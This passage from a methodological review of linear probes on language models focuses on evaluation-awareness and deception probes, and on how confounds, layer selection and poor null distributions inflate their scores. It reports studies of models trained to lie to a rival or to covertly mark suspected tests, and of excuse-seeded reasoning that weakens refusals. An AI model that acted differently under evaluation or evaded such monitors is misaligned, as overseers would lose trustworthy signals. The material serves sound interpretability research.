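| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

With the first framing, larger models seem more aware of being tested, and with the last they seem less aware. Of the 36 correlations, 21 were positive and 15 negative. Two earlier studies also disagreed about the direction. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported that the score rises with size, while Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found that it falls.

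Noël answers the objection that the framings were unrealistically varied by noting that both published correlations fall within the range the framings produced. This is a weak defence, because that range runs from −0.99 to +0.94 and contains nearly every possible correlation. The repeatability of the slopes is a better defence. When Noël split the items into halves and recomputed each framing's slope on both, the two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a correction for the smaller samples. A framing therefore orders these four models fairly consistently, although four models are too few to establish that a fifth would follow the trend. Two other model families, with six and four sizes, also gave correlations of both signs.

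The directions also differed between framings. Two directions from the same framing but different items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Directions from different framings averaged 0.37. This follows from the sum at the start of this section, because an introduction about supervisors reading transcripts adds the ideas of supervisors, transcripts and a test to the prompt, and the difference of means includes all three.

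### Why more items don't repair the comparison

Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for measurements that depend on the tester's choices. Suppose a school ranks its pupils by a single essay. Having ten teachers mark each essay would make the marks more precise, but a new topic would still change the ranking, because some pupils know more about football and others about history. To fix this, the school needs more topics. In the probing studies, the framings correspond to topics and the items to teachers.

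The generalizability coefficient is roughly the share of the variation between models' scores that would carry over to a repeat with newly chosen framings and items. For $k$ framings and $n$ blocks of items, it is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \frac{1}{k}V_{\text{framing}} + \frac{1}{n}V_{\text{item}} + \frac{1}{kn}V_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance between models after averaging over everything else. The term $V_{\text{framing}}$ measures how much the differences between models vary across framings, $V_{\text{item}}$ measures how much they vary across items, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remainder. A framing that raises every model's score equally doesn't lower the coefficient, because it doesn't change the models' ranking.

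With one framing, the coefficient was 0.018. Adding items shrinks only the terms divided by $n$, so an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.021. $V_{\text{framing}}$ is therefore about 47 times as large as $V_{\text{model}}$. With unlimited framings and the original items, the coefficient would reach 0.541.

Researchers conventionally ask for 0.80. Noël estimates that reaching it would take about nine framings if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest. An analysis that treats the two kinds of introduction separately gives 56 evaluation introductions. The number needed is therefore very uncertain, but most studies have used one.

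Differences between the Qwen2.5 models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in their scores, compared with 3.2% for the Qwen3 family and 13.1% for OLMo-2. A small share doesn't by itself make the probe a bad instrument. Averaged over all 36 framings, the Qwen2.5 models' scores differed by only 0.023, so perhaps these models really are about equally aware of being tested. Either way, results from one framing can't support a claim about how awareness changes with model size.

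### A scoring set that word counts can sort

The 400 items also confound the label with format. Those labelled as tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and those labelled as deployment are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, relying on words such as "choices" for tests and "write" for requests. The classifier was trained on these labels and the probes weren't, so its score doesn't show that word counts beat the probes. But any direction that partly follows format will separate the two groups.

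To measure how much this helps, Noël took the roughly 200 prompt pairs that Manek had used and flipped a coin for each pair to decide which prompt to label as the test. The average difference then has no consistent relation to evaluation. Unlike an ordinary random-label control, this one shuffles only the labels used to compute the direction. The scoring items keep their real labels and their difference in format, so the control measures how well an arbitrary direction can do on them.

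Across four models and two prompt layouts, content-free directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, and the content-free directions averaged 0.220 with one layout and 0.203 with the other. They score this well partly because the scoring method takes the best layer and counts a backwards ranking as a success. Chaudhary and colleagues' result held up better, since its correlation with size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56 when Noël corrected for the choice of layer, but Noël couldn't run the stronger check with content-free directions on their models.

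### What the remedies cost

The two texts in a minimal pair differ only in the variable, so the other differences in the sum cancel. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its direction from 16 pairs that shared a task and matched in style, length and topic, and states that the probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features. Noël's results make that doubtful, because the words that express the variable also have other attributes.

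Minimal pairs can also be too narrow. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested published probes on models playing characters who contradict the facts. Most had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94, and only the two built from minimal contrast pairs failed. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) suggested that probes trained on narrow contrasts rely on hedging and short answers, and found that more varied training data helped. A researcher who uses minimal pairs therefore needs to express the variable in many different ways.

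Crossed designs control for a correlate that the researcher already suspects. Some of the lie detectors had apparently failed to distinguish telling the truth from following instructions. A new probe, trained on examples where the two conflict, reached 0.98 on the same characters. But each additional two-valued attribute doubles the number of groups, so ten attributes would need 1,024 groups. Some groups are also rare in natural data, which is why Devbunova had to settle for MuTual. Nor does the design control for a correlate that nobody thought of. On Gemma 4, one published lie detector was nearly perfect on three datasets designed to expose confounds but scored 0.171 in a role-play condition.

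Testing on new templates or datasets takes less work, but it catches only correlates that change from one dataset to the next. If every benchmark has lettered options, a probe that detects lettered options instead of the variable will pass. The most informative new data contain the correlate without the variable. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned models, describes honest texts with deceptive-looking features, such as sarcasm and recital, which often set off published deception probes. A low score on new data does not prove that the probe relied on a correlate, because the drop may come from unfamiliar sentences. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, accuracy on new sets of sentences varied with their similarity to the training set in length and vocabulary.

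A text-only baseline shows how much of a probe's score the wording could explain. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) found that word frequencies alone could sort questions into six levels of complexity with 73% accuracy, so a probe on that dataset has to beat 73%, not the 17% expected from guessing. Garg made the same comparison for probes that identify a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The published probes had accuracies of 94% to 98%, and classifiers given only the text of the conversations reached 92% to 98%.

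This doesn't show that the model failed to represent the user. Another model wrote the conversations to reveal those attributes, so both the text and the activations should contain them. Stimuli with misleading wording would be more informative. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted which capabilities a request calls for. They beat the best text classifier by 94% to 86% on ordinary requests, and by 60% to 39% on requests with misleading cues. The wider gap on misleading requests suggests that the probes read more than wording, but the probes also dropped 34 points, which suggests that they relied on wording to some extent.

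Researchers can also use a text-only classifier to clean a dataset before training probes. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) applies this method to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Namjoo and colleagues found that a classifier could separate correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.715 without seeing the questions, using only six features, including negation, hedging and length. Removing the most revealing pairs lowered the AUROC to 0.528 but left a smaller dataset.

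Another easy baseline is a probe on the model's input embeddings, layer 0. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained a sentiment probe on Gemma 3 1B and tested it on adjectives that hadn't appeared in training. It was already 100% accurate at layer 0, because words like "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings. Selectivity peaked at 0.73 and didn't reveal the problem. A two-way control should score about 0.5, so a selectivity that high also means the control scored far below chance on the 48 test prompts.

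Leung then crossed each adjective with negation, so that "wonderful" and "not terrible" were positive while "terrible" and "not wonderful" were negative. No single word predicts the label in this design. The probe's accuracy was exactly 50% at layer 0 and rose to 100% by layer 8, which is much better evidence that the model had combined the words.

Leung averaged the activations over the whole prompt. The baseline is less useful for a probe on the final prompt token, which is often the same for every prompt, so the probe starts at chance whatever it later detects. Sahoo and colleagues' probe also rose from near chance to 100%, even though it could have been detecting format throughout.

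Regressing out a nuisance variable needs no new stimuli, and it does little harm when the nuisance is only weakly related to the variable. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* removed the part of the probe scores predictable from the model's next-token uncertainty. The AUROC hardly changed and stayed above 0.70 in all 12 model-dataset combinations, so these probes weren't simply detecting uncertainty.

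### When the correlate belongs to the variable

If a nuisance variable has a correlation of $r$ with the variable of interest, regressing it out removes a share $r^2$ of the variance in the variable of interest. Truth and probability correlated at 0.95 in Marks and Tegmark's Spanish translations, so regressing out probability would leave less than 10% of the variance in truth. In Sahoo and colleagues' study, the benchmark completely determined the label, so nothing would remain. Better stimuli can often lower the correlation, for example by including improbable true statements, but for some variables, removing the correlate changes the variable itself.

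Evaluation awareness probably can't be fully isolated from the format of the prompt. Lettered options are good evidence that a question comes from a test, and a model that uses them to recognise a test is still aware that it is being tested. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, without discussing this in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the symbol gives each prompt a label that doesn't depend on which dataset the prompt came from.

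The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU's multiple-choice questions but only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench's harmful requests, although both are benchmarks. Adding a statement to the prompt that this was not an evaluation cut the rate on MMLU to 0.1%, so the symbol doesn't simply mark a format. Training may have strengthened the link with format, however, because Donnelly and colleagues kept only benchmark prompts that had produced the symbol and chat prompts that hadn't. For this model at least, matching the format of the two classes would remove its main cue for recognising a test.

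The probes performed poorly even with format differences left in. Donnelly and colleagues built ten probes on the original model and used them to predict the symbol just before the trained model began its reasoning. Directions from contrasting prompts had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56 over four datasets, and the best probe reached 0.661. One direction scored 0.931 on a set of reasoning tasks, but the prompt's first word alone scored 0.973 on the same set. Some of the failure may come from moving the probes to a retrained model. Still, a probe that separates benchmarks from chats can evidently be poor at predicting which prompts the model itself classifies as tests.

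Whether to remove format differences therefore depends on the claim. A monitor can rely on them as long as the tests it has to recognise keep looking like tests. To claim that a model would notice a well-disguised test, a researcher has to match the formats of the test and non-test prompts and accept a lower probe score.

Matching can also distort comparisons between models. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small open models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their answers. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models under 5 billion parameters, compared with about 60% for the larger ones. Such explanations are weak evidence of what drives a model's answer. But if they are roughly right, removing format cues would weaken the signal most in the smallest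 models, and evaluation awareness could seem to grow with size because of the stimuli alone.

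## Which null distribution should a probe be compared with?

However carefully a researcher chooses the stimuli, a probe's score means little without something to compare it with. The usual comparison is with guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. But a researcher who tries 30 layers and reports the best one will usually beat 0.5 on pure noise. A better comparison is a null distribution, the spread of scores that the same procedure gives when the effect in question is absent. Researchers can remove an effect in several ways, which rule out different explanations:

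| Null | What it keeps | What it breaks | What a score above it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted labels | The activations and the label frequencies | Every link between labels and activations | Luck, including luck in choosing a layer |
| Isotropic random directions | The number of dimensions | Any relation between the direction and the activations | Overlap that arbitrary directions in such a space would have |
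| Covariance-matched random directions | Where the activations vary, and how much | Any further relation to the variable | Overlap that arises because activations vary mostly along a few directions |
| Synthetic activations | The mean and covariance of the real activations | Everything else about them | Patterns that the covariance alone would produce |
| Null stimuli | The model and chosen properties of the texts | The variable under study | Scores that the chosen properties could explain |

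Covariance matching applies to directions or synthetic activations. Null stimuli are inputs to the model, usually matched to the real texts on properties such as length and word frequency. Even with this matching, the model's activations on the null stimuli may not have the same covariance as its activations on the real texts.

### How choosing the best score raises chance

Take a fixed direction that has no relation to truth and score it on 100 true and 100 false statements. Its AUROC will be 0.5 on average, but any one result can land above or below that. With $n_1$ true and $n_0$ false statements, the standard deviation is

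$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}} = \sqrt{\frac{201}{120{,}000}} \approx 0.041$$

The formula comes from the Mann–Whitney test, which counts correctly ordered pairs just as AUROC does.

Many studies also treat an AUROC far below 0.5 as a success, with good reason, since a probe with no information would score about 0.5. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A truth probe fitted on the ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival prompts. This doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth, because the probe ranked almost every pair backwards. On the ally prompts, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so the probe could have learned either. A probe fitted on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000.

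Taking the larger of $A$ and $1-A$ gives a backwards probe credit for its information, but it also means that no score can be below 0.5. Taking the best of several layers raises the null further. If 30 layers gave independent results, the scores on pure noise would be:

| Reported score | Median on noise | Level that 5% of noise scores exceed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC at one layer | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Larger of $A$ and $1-A$ at one layer | 0.53 | 0.58 |
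| Larger of $A$ and $1-A$, best of 30 layers | 0.59 | 0.63 |

A published AUROC of 0.60 could therefore be clearly above chance or within the range expected by chance, depending on how many scores the researcher chose it from. Noël's scoring method used both kinds of selection.

Real layers aren't independent. Each one adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers contain nearly the same vector, and picking the best of 30 may raise the score by chance only as much as picking the best of five or ten independent layers. No simple formula gives this equivalent number, so the researcher has to rerun the whole selection under the null. In each run, the researcher shuffles the labels once, refits the probe at every layer with those shuffled labels, applies the larger-of rule, and keeps the best score. The best scores from many runs form the null distribution. Using a different shuffle for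 each layer would destroy the correlation between layers and make the null too high. If the researcher also chose among tokens or penalties, each run has to repeat those choices too. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the layer on one set of statements and score it on another, in which case the single-layer null applies.

### Permuted labels

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a careful version of the basic procedure. Its probes predict a belief, meaning a set of probabilities about the hidden state of the process that generated a sequence. To build the null distribution, the researchers permuted the beliefs across training examples, refitted the probe with the same settings, and tested it on examples with the correct beliefs. This preserves the overall distribution of beliefs but breaks their connection with the activations. They ran the test because a flexible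 enough linear map might fit any target. A held-out test already rules out that explanation, much as it does for random labels on individual prompts, but the permutations also show how much scores vary by chance.

Refitting matters because a probe's score depends partly on which items it was trained on. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) compared two ways of estimating this variation, using simulated activations with no real effect. The tests were supposed to give false positives at most 5% of the time. The false positive rate was 3% to 9% when the items were resampled and the fitted probe was kept fixed, and 2% to 2.5% when the labels were permuted and the probe was refitted.

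With ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, a researcher can test thousands of sets of labels without refitting the probe each time. The held-out predictions are the labels multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the activations, so the researcher can compute the matrix once and then do one multiplication for each new set of labels. Logistic regression doesn't allow this. With 1,000 items in each class and 2,048 dimensions, Braun needed about 9 seconds for 2,000 permutations, including the preparation, compared with an estimated 1.9 hours for refitting each probe separately.

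A permutation test also assumes that, if there is no effect, every ordering of the labels is equally likely. This assumption fails when labels come in runs. Suppose a researcher labels every token in some long documents by topic. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations and usually the same label, so with a random split the probe can do well by matching each test token to its neighbours in the training set. Permuting the labels of individual tokens breaks up the runs, so the scores in the null distribution are too low.

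Neuroscientists face a related problem with recordings made over time. A randomisation test compares the data with versions in which the researcher has redrawn the variables the experiment controls. In many behavioural experiments, the next stimulus depends on what the animal just did, so the researcher can't redraw the stimuli freely. Harris and Miller (2023) instead redraw them conditionally in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*. In the document example, the researcher should keep all tokens from one document together when splitting the data and permuting the labels.

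For a single long series, the researcher can shift the labels in time by a random amount, which keeps runs of identical labels intact. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used such shifts to test whether six measures of change in a model's unembedding matrix were high at the same time in training. The measures were high together early in the training of three Pythia models ($p = 0.005$ for the two smaller models and $0.04$ for the largest). The result for OLMo-2 was unclear ($p = 0.12$).

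A probe can be more accurate with real labels than with shuffled ones even if the model's training contributed nothing. Using Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues trained probes to identify who receives an object in a short story about two people. With shuffled labels, the probes' accuracy stayed below 56%. With real labels, it was 92.8% before the model had received any training. Anyone making a claim about what the model learned therefore has to compare the trained model's probe accuracy with 92.8%.

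Untrained networks can also supply a whole null distribution instead of a single baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment on the coordinates of places with Pythia-160M and 100 copies that kept its trained word embeddings but had random weights in every transformer block. At the last layer, probes on these copies still reached an $R^2$ of about 0.38. In a second experiment, on the sentiment of film reviews, only probes on the middle layers of BERT did significantly better than probes on randomised models. This null keeps the input and the architecture but removes what the blocks learned, so the margin by which a probe beats it shows how much that learning added.

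### Random directions

Some claims are about a probe's direction rather than its score. A researcher may use cosine similarity to test whether truth probes from two datasets point the same way, or may project the direction for refusing a request onto a subspace for moral concepts and use the projection's length to test whether the direction lies in that subspace. Researchers often compare both measures with the values that random directions give.

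The simplest way to draw a random direction is from an isotropic distribution, in which every direction is equally likely. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two such directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.1 is then more than six standard deviations from zero. But activations vary more in some directions than in others, and this affects a probe's direction, so a cosine of 0.1 may be unremarkable for two probes fitted to the same activations, even if they predict unrelated things.

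The participation ratio measures how unevenly the activations spread. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, it is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio (PR) is $k$ if the variance is spread equally over $k$ directions. It also indicates roughly how similar random directions will be. For two directions drawn independently from a normal distribution with the covariance of the activations, the expected squared dot product, divided by the product of the expected squared lengths, is exactly $1/PR$. A typical cosine is therefore around $1/\sqrt{PR}$. If the participation ratio is 100, a typical cosine is around 0.1, however many dimensions the model has.

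*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports an effective dimension below 100 for truth data in a space of 8,192 dimensions. The plain cosine between two truth probes accounted for 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data, while a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data accounted for 98%. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. Two probes can have almost perpendicular weights and still rank the statements in nearly the same order if their weights differ mostly in directions along which the activations barely vary. The correlation between scores is therefore usually a better guide to whether two probes detect the same thing than a plain cosine compared with an isotropic null.

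A covariance-matched null takes the uneven spread into account by drawing each direction $v$ from $N(0, S)$, where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the real activations. To find how much such a direction overlaps with a subspace, let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The projection then has an expected squared length of $\mathrm{tr}(U^\top S U)$, and the whole direction has an expected squared length of $\mathrm{tr}(S)$. The expected share is

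$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(U^\top S U)}{\mathrm{tr}(S)}$$

which is the share of the activations' variance that lies in the subspace. For isotropic directions, $S$ is the identity matrix, and a subspace of $r$ dimensions gets $r/d$.

Suppose that activations have 100 dimensions, that the first holds 59% of the variance, and that the other 99 share the remaining 41% equally, at 0.41% each. The participation ratio is 2.9. A three-dimensional subspace made of the first axis and two others holds $59\% + 2 \times 0.41\%$, or about 60% of the variance, and one made of three of the other axes holds about 1%:

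| Null | Subspace with the large axis | Subspace without it |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 3% | 3% |
| Covariance-matched | 60% | 1% |

Each of these figures is one average divided by another. If the researcher instead computes the share for each random direction and then averages, the 60% becomes about 41%, because some directions have only a small component along the large axis. But the share exceeds about 85% for one direction in 20, so a probe direction would have to lie almost entirely in the subspace to look unusual against this null. Against the isotropic null, a share of 20% would look like strong evidence of a connection, though it might only show that the probe's direction had a moderate component along the large axis.

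The covariance-matched null can also be too strict because the covariance includes variance that the probed variable causes. If truth strongly affects the activations, random directions drawn from $N(0,S)$ will tend to partly align with the truth direction. Subtracting each class's mean before estimating $S$ avoids this for the variable that defines the classes.

Comparison with covariance-matched random directions can show that an apparent effect isn't specific to the probe's direction. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) made this comparison for the refusal direction in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model. Reblitz-Richardson began the model's reasoning about harmful requests with increasingly strong excuses for them. The activation moved steadily away from refusal along the refusal direction, but it moved as far along about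 one in five of the random directions ($p$ between 0.17 and 0.23), so the movement wasn't specific to refusal. The strongest excuses did make the model comply with 6 of 10 requests it had been refusing, which is better evidence that they weakened its decision to refuse than the movement of the activation.

### When a few dimensions hold most of the variance

Language models often have a few coordinates with enormous values, known as massive activations. Reblitz-Richardson encountered them when measuring how much of various directions lay in a three-dimensional moral subspace, built from differences of means for moral concepts. Each score is the length of a unit vector's projection onto the subspace. In Qwen2.5-7B, 5% of covariance-matched random directions scored above 0.92, which means that over 84% of their squared length lay in the subspace, so a real direction could score almost no higher.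 Reblitz-Richardson calls a null like this saturated.

A single coordinate held 59% of the variance in Qwen, the same share as in the worked example, and in both cases 5% of random directions exceed about 0.92. The close match is partly luck, since Qwen's other coordinates don't share the remaining variance equally. The largest coordinate held 32% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B and only 1.4% in OLMo-3-7B. In Llama, the level that 5% of random directions exceeded was just 0.36 for projections, which isn't saturated in any ordinary sense. But the cosine null was much worse there, with 5% of random pairs above 0.90.

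The participation ratios were 1.0 for Qwen, 1.5 for Llama and 43 for OLMo. A single coordinate with 59% of the variance couldn't bring the ratio down to 1.0, so Qwen's large coordinates probably vary together along one dominant direction.

The main fix is to standardise the activations, by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and then recompute both the directions and the null distribution. This raised the participation ratios to 39 for Qwen, 89 for Llama and 94 for OLMo. OLMo had no dominant coordinate to begin with, and its results led to the same conclusion before and after standardising, which suggests that standardising didn't create the effect being tested.

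A second repair is to remove every coordinate that holds more than 5% of the variance. The two repairs disagreed about whether the refusal direction lay in the moral subspace more than the control directions did:

| Repair | Refusal direction | Control directions |
|---|---|---|
| Standardising | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Removing large coordinates | 0.21 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

The conclusion reversed because the control scores rose, while the score for refusal hardly changed. Reporting only one of the repairs would have hidden this. The same disagreement appeared in Llama. Reblitz-Richardson recommends changing the prompt format or the token position in such cases instead of choosing a repair. This seems right, because each repair changes what the test measures. Standardising gives a nearly constant coordinate as much variance as any other and can flatten real structure, while removing the large coordinates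 discards any information they carry.

### A positive control the test couldn't detect

In another case, Reblitz-Richardson tested directions that should have passed. Using the control token just before OLMo's answer, Reblitz-Richardson left out one moral direction at a time, built the subspace from the others, and projected the missing direction onto it. These positive controls should have overlapped clearly with the subspace, but they scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the covariance-matched null's 95th percentile of 0.557. Since the test failed to detect directions known to be moral, a low score for refusal at this token couldn't show that refusal is unrelated to morality.

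The paper describes the positive controls as projecting less than random directions do. That overstates the result, because the controls were compared with 0.557, which only one random direction in 20 exceeds. The participation ratio at this token was 14.7, so a typical random direction should score about $\sqrt{3/14.7} = 0.45$, which is within the range of the positive controls. The positive controls looked like ordinary random directions, so the test is useless at this token.

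The null was high here because the activations at this token vary along few directions, not because of massive activations. The largest coordinate held 0.2% of the variance, and standardising lowered the null only to 0.52. The participation ratios at the corresponding tokens of Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS were 8.6, 10.2 and 9.4. At the last token of the request itself, they were 62.8 for OLMo, 42.4 for Qwen and 97.3 for Llama.

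The participation ratio needs its own reference because it can't exceed the number of prompts minus one, or 63 for 64 prompts, even when the activations fill the whole space. Reblitz-Richardson computes this reference by shuffling each coordinate separately across prompts, which keeps the variances but destroys the correlations. At their control tokens, the four models' participation ratios were between 4% and 8% of the reference. A low value is only a warning that the test may fail. The test still worked on GPT-OSS, which was at 8%, since its positive control scored 0.53 against a null of 0.48.

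Even with the right null, a low score is easy to overinterpret. At OLMo's control token, Reblitz-Richardson found no cosine above 0.10 between the directions for refusal and moral judgement, while the null's 95th percentile was 0.41. If the null is roughly normal, more than a third of random pairs would have a cosine that small, so the result is evidence of neither a connection nor the active separation that Reblitz-Richardson infers from it.

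All of these results come from one author's research programme. Reblitz-Richardson studied four models and established each failure on only one or two of them. The paper includes only the failures the author caught, so we can't tell from it how often such checks miss a problem. The algebra of covariance-matched directions doesn't depend on these results, and researchers can easily check their own models for large coordinates.

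### Synthetic activations

A researcher can also replace the activations with random vectors that have the same mean and covariance, then rerun the full analysis. For an ordinary probe, this adds little to permuting the labels. The random vectors are unrelated to the labels, so the probe again scores about 50% on held-out vectors. He et al. ran a simpler control with random Gaussian features, and the probes stayed near chance.

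Synthetic activations are more useful for testing claims about shape, for example that the activations for the twelve months form a ring. The precedent comes from neuroscience. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, asked whether patterns reported in the joint activity of many neurons were just by-products of simpler features of the data. They generated surrogate data with the same covariances across neurons, times and experimental conditions as the real recordings, but otherwise random. If a pattern is just as strong in the surrogate data, those covariances are enough to explain it.

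For probes, the covariance between items can matter as much as the covariance between dimensions. In the earlier example of tokens labelled by topic, neighbouring tokens have similar activations. If their synthetic vectors are similar too, a probe tested on a random split will score above 50% even though the vectors contain no information about the topic. Synthetic vectors drawn independently for each token would not reproduce this effect.

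### Null stimuli

Null stimuli go through the real model, so the researcher doesn't have to assume that activations are normally distributed. A precedent in neuroscience is *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations* (Norman-Haignere and McDermott, 2018), which compared the auditory cortex's responses to natural sounds with its responses to synthetic sounds matched to them under a model. Where the responses differ, the matched properties can't fully explain the response to natural sounds.

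He and colleagues used matched sets of tokens in a similar way, but probed weights instead of activations. Each row of the unembedding matrix belongs to one token, and they wanted to know when in training these rows begin to reflect what words mean. For each of 35 categories from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, they trained a linear probe to distinguish its tokens, such as nouns for animals, from the rest of the vocabulary.

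Animal nouns may also differ from other tokens in frequency or length, and a probe could use those differences. He and colleagues drew random sets of tokens that were similar to the category's tokens in frequency, length, spacing, character type and row size but had no common meaning, and trained a probe to recognise each set. For a second null, they shuffled the category labels only among tokens that were similar in these ways. The same designs would work for activations if the researcher placed the tokens in prompts.

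In Pythia-160M, median probe accuracy on the real categories rose from 49.9% at the start of training to 87.4% at the end. Accuracy exceeded the 95th percentile of both null distributions for 33 of the 35 categories by step 512, and for all 35 by step 1,000. A probe given only the superficial properties did well on some categories early in training, but from step 512 onward, probes on the rows had higher median accuracy.

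One of those 35 successes was false. The vocabulary contains several forms of many words, such as "dog" and "Dog", and 37% of the category tokens in the test data had another form of the same word in the training data. When He and colleagues kept all the forms of a word on the same side of the split, accuracy on the category of nouns for relations was 50% throughout training. The earlier probe had succeeded on that category only because its training data contained other forms of the test words. Comparison with the nulls did not reveal this, presumably because a random set of tokens rarely contains several forms of one word. Accuracy on the other categories remained high, with a final median of 84.1%, but the case shows that a score can beat carefully matched null stimuli because of an unmatched property.

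### A correction noisier than the null

Researchers can also use null stimuli to estimate a bias and subtract it. The subtraction introduces its own error, as Braun found when trying to detect benchmark contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. Braun trained probes to separate suspect questions from reference questions that the model hadn't seen. If the model recognises the suspect questions, the probes should separate the two sets better than differences in wording alone would allow.

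Subtracting a text-only baseline's accuracy from the best layer's accuracy is an unreliable way to control for wording. In simulations with no contamination, this comparison gave false positives 3% of the time when the baseline had 96 features and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. The larger baseline learned less well from the same amount of data, so its accuracy was lower and less was subtracted. Braun therefore used a weighted sum of the probes' accuracies across layers. The weights rise with depth and add up to zero, so any baseline that is the same at every layer cancels.

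This score can still be wrong if differences in wording become easier or harder to read in deeper layers. Braun built a placebo comparison from reference questions alone to correct for this. The two placebo groups differ in wording about as much as the real sets do, but the model has seen neither. Subtracting the placebo score lowered the false-positive rate from 72% to 5% in the worst simulation.

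The real test used a model with 1.4 billion parameters that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated with a random part of PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning. Because the part was random, the questions the model had seen should differ in wording from the unseen ones only by chance, and a classifier given only the text separated them with 51% accuracy. Braun ran four tests, using questions the model had seen either 7 or 50 times and two lengths of text. One test gave $p = 0.0075$, but it used questions seen 7 times, and the test with 50 repetitions and the same length of text found nothing.

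The permutation null had treated the placebo score as fixed, although the score depends on how the reference questions are divided. When Braun recomputed the score with eight random divisions, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null across the four tests, and 1.31 times for the apparent detection. If the two sources of error are independent, the correct null for that detection is wider by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 1.31^2} \approx 1.65$, which raises Braun's $p$-value to 0.0745. This $p$-value is approximate because the placebo and the real comparison share some reference questions and eight divisions give only a rough standard deviation. The problem did not appear in the simulations because Braun divided the placebo groups there by a close measure of the property that made the items differ. In real text, the researcher has to guess that property.

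Selectivity has the same weakness when the control score comes from a single random assignment of labels. A researcher who subtracts that score should repeat the random assignment and include the variation in control scores in the uncertainty of the result.

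## At which token should the probe read?

A probe's result can depend heavily on which token's vector it gets. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier ones, the vector at token $t$ after layer $\ell$ has the form

$$h_\ell(t) = F_\ell(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Most studies read the final prompt token, at position $T$. In a chat model, this is often a fixed token of the chat template. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* and many other studies use it because it is the only prompt token that can attend to the whole prompt. The model also computes the first word of its answer from this token's vector.

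The formula shows what a vector can depend on but not what it contains, so a probe's result can still mislead for several reasons. The two classes may end in different tokens. The probe may read the answer the model is about to write instead of the variable behind it. The variable may be readable only at earlier tokens. The researcher may also have tried many positions and reported the best one.

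### Classes that end in different tokens

Suppose every test prompt in a study of evaluation awareness ends in "?", every ordinary request ends in ".", and the probe reads the last token. Before the first layer, that token's vector is just its embedding (some older models add a vector for the position), so all the test prompts share one vector and all the requests share another. A linear probe can separate the two perfectly before the model has computed anything.

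The problem persists after the embedding layer, because the difference between the two punctuation marks stays in the residual stream unless some layer cancels it. It also occurs when the classes differ only partly in punctuation. If 90% of the tests and 20% of the requests end in "?", a probe that reads only the punctuation mark is right on 90% of the tests and 80% of the requests, or 85% overall.

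Adding the same suffix to every prompt keeps Leung's layer-0 baseline from revealing this confound but doesn't remove it, because the first attention layer can already copy information about the "?" into the suffix. A researcher also has to match the last token before the suffix across classes, or at least report how well a classifier does given only that token.

When both classes end in the same token, the choice of token may not matter much. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared bare statements, which end in a full stop, with prompts that put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the truth directions for simple facts in the two formats were almost perpendicular. To test whether the colon caused this, the study replaced it with a full stop. The new directions were close to those read at the colon, especially in later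 layers, and just as far as before from those for bare statements.

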